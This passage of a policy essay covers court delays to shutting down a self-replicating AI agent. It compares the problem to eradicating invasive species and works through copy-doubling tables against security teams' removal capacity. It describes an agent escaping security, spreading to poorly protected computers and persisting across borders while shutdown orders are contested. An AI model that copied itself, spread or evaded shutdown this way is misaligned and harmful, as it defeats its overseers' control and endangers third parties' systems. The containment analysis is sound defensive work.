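A lawsuit delays a shutdown only if the authorities have to wait for the result, and often they do not. The Commerce Department's letter took effect immediately, and by the time Legion sued, Anthropic had kept Fable 5 disabled for 11 days. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* describes stopping access first and settling the technical dispute later as the conservative course for officials who fear a leak of dangerous capabilities. Opponents then have to persuade a judge to suspend an order that is already in force.

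A judge might well refuse to suspend the shutdown, because a hostile agent's growth would be strong evidence that suspending it would harm others. By contrast, the swans that Judge Sullivan protected in Maryland were increasing only slowly.

The San Francisco ruling in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows that judges sometimes suspend a government order even when the government cites national security. A suspension is more likely if the order's legal basis is weak, and no court had tested the use of export controls against Fable 5 when the department sent its letter. Officials who expect to lose in court may also hold back before a judge orders them to, as they did for most of the delay in Maryland.

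National borders are a harder problem than any single court. The American order affected British customers because Anthropic could switch off the service they used. A copy on a British company's own machine would have kept running until a British authority acted, and a British court might then have heard objections.

When many countries are involved, at least one is likely to suspend the shutdown. If copies of an agent were running in 20 countries, and each country had a 5 per cent chance of a court suspending the shutdown, the chance of at least one suspension would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. Both inputs are invented, and the calculation assumes that the courts decide independently. The agent could then spread back from that country to the others, as ruddy ducks do. A copy of a model can reach any poorly protected computer on the internet, whereas animals need a route across the border.

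A court's suspension of the shutdown in one country would matter less if other countries could keep the agent's copies there from reaching them. They could block the addresses the agent uses, repair the weaknesses it exploits and ask cloud companies to look for it. This containment might keep eradication possible until the court had decided.

### Why a shutdown can be reversible

The argument that killing cannot be undone helped to save Maryland's swans. The same reasoning favours the authorities when an AI agent is spreading. If they shut it down and lose the case, they can restart it from a stored copy, but if they let it run while the court decides, they cannot easily recall the copies that spread.

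This suggests a compromise that is not possible with animals. A judge could let the authorities stop all the copies immediately but require them to keep one stored copy and its records until the case is over. Such an order would address much of the objection based on AI welfare. It would also preserve evidence that investigators could use to learn how the agent had spread.

Some losses would still be permanent, such as the ground Legion said it was losing to competitors. A hospital or power company that depended on an agent could suffer worse harm. The government could compensate for financial losses, and Florida's experience with citrus trees suggests this would make the order easier to defend. The government could also give essential users a few hours to switch to another system. During the suspension of Fable 5, Anthropic sent new conversations to other Claude models, so most customers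 still had a model to use, though a less capable one.

A stored copy is also a danger, because if somebody stole it, the agent could return after a successful removal, much as a pet squirrel could start a new population. The authorities would have to keep the copy off any network and limit how many people can access it. This is easier than guarding a breeding pair, but the agent would presumably have already escaped somebody's security once.

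### A 14-day order and three doubling times

American federal courts can issue a temporary restraining order before the other side can respond. The order lasts at most 14 days, though the judge can extend it by the same period for good cause, or for longer if the other side agrees. Fourteen days is therefore a reasonable figure for a short legal delay. The table compares it with an extended order and with the 200 days that Anthropic waited for a ruling in Washington, and shows how much the number of copies would grow during each delay if nothing limited their growth. The doubling times are illustrations, not estimates.

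| Assumed doubling time | 14 days | 28 days | 200 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 16,384-fold | 268 million-fold | Far beyond any possible number |
| One week | 4-fold | 16-fold | About 400 million-fold |
| One year | 1.03-fold | 1.05-fold | 1.5-fold |

The largest figures mean only that the agent would have spread as far as it could. If copies double every day, their number would double before even a next-morning hearing, so the authorities would have to act before any court could hear the case. A judge could take several months without making the task much larger if copies double only every year.

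The result is least obvious for a doubling time of one week, because it depends on the starting number of copies. Suppose that security teams can remove 1,000 copies a day. The number of copies grows by about 10.4 per cent a day, so the teams can reduce it only if there are fewer than about 9,600 copies.

| Copies when the order begins | Work needed without the order | Copies after 14 days | Work needed afterwards |
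|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 day | 2,000 | 3 days |
| 2,000 | 3 days | 8,000 | 19 days |
| 3,000 | 4 days | 12,000 | No end |

The same court order is a nuisance in the first case but ends the chance of eradication in the last. Doubling the number of teams would make eradication possible again, since they could then cope with up to about 19,200 copies. Security teams might also find a way to remove many copies at once, as the FBI did with PlugX. That would suddenly raise the number of copies they could cope with, which rarely happens when eradicating animals.

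No one appears to have published a measurement of an AI agent spreading across other people's computers. Researchers have tested in laboratories whether models can copy themselves, but a successful test does not show how fast copies would multiply against real defences. The attack on Hugging Face does not provide a growth rate either, because OpenAI had started the nearly 700 agents that took part, and that figure counts participants rather than copies made by other copies.

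The authorities could roughly estimate how fast an AI agent was spreading by counting its copies twice. If they found 200 copies on a Monday and 300 on the Thursday, the number would be doubling about every five days. But some of the additional copies might be ones that investigators had missed on Monday, so they would have to check the same computers in the same way both times.
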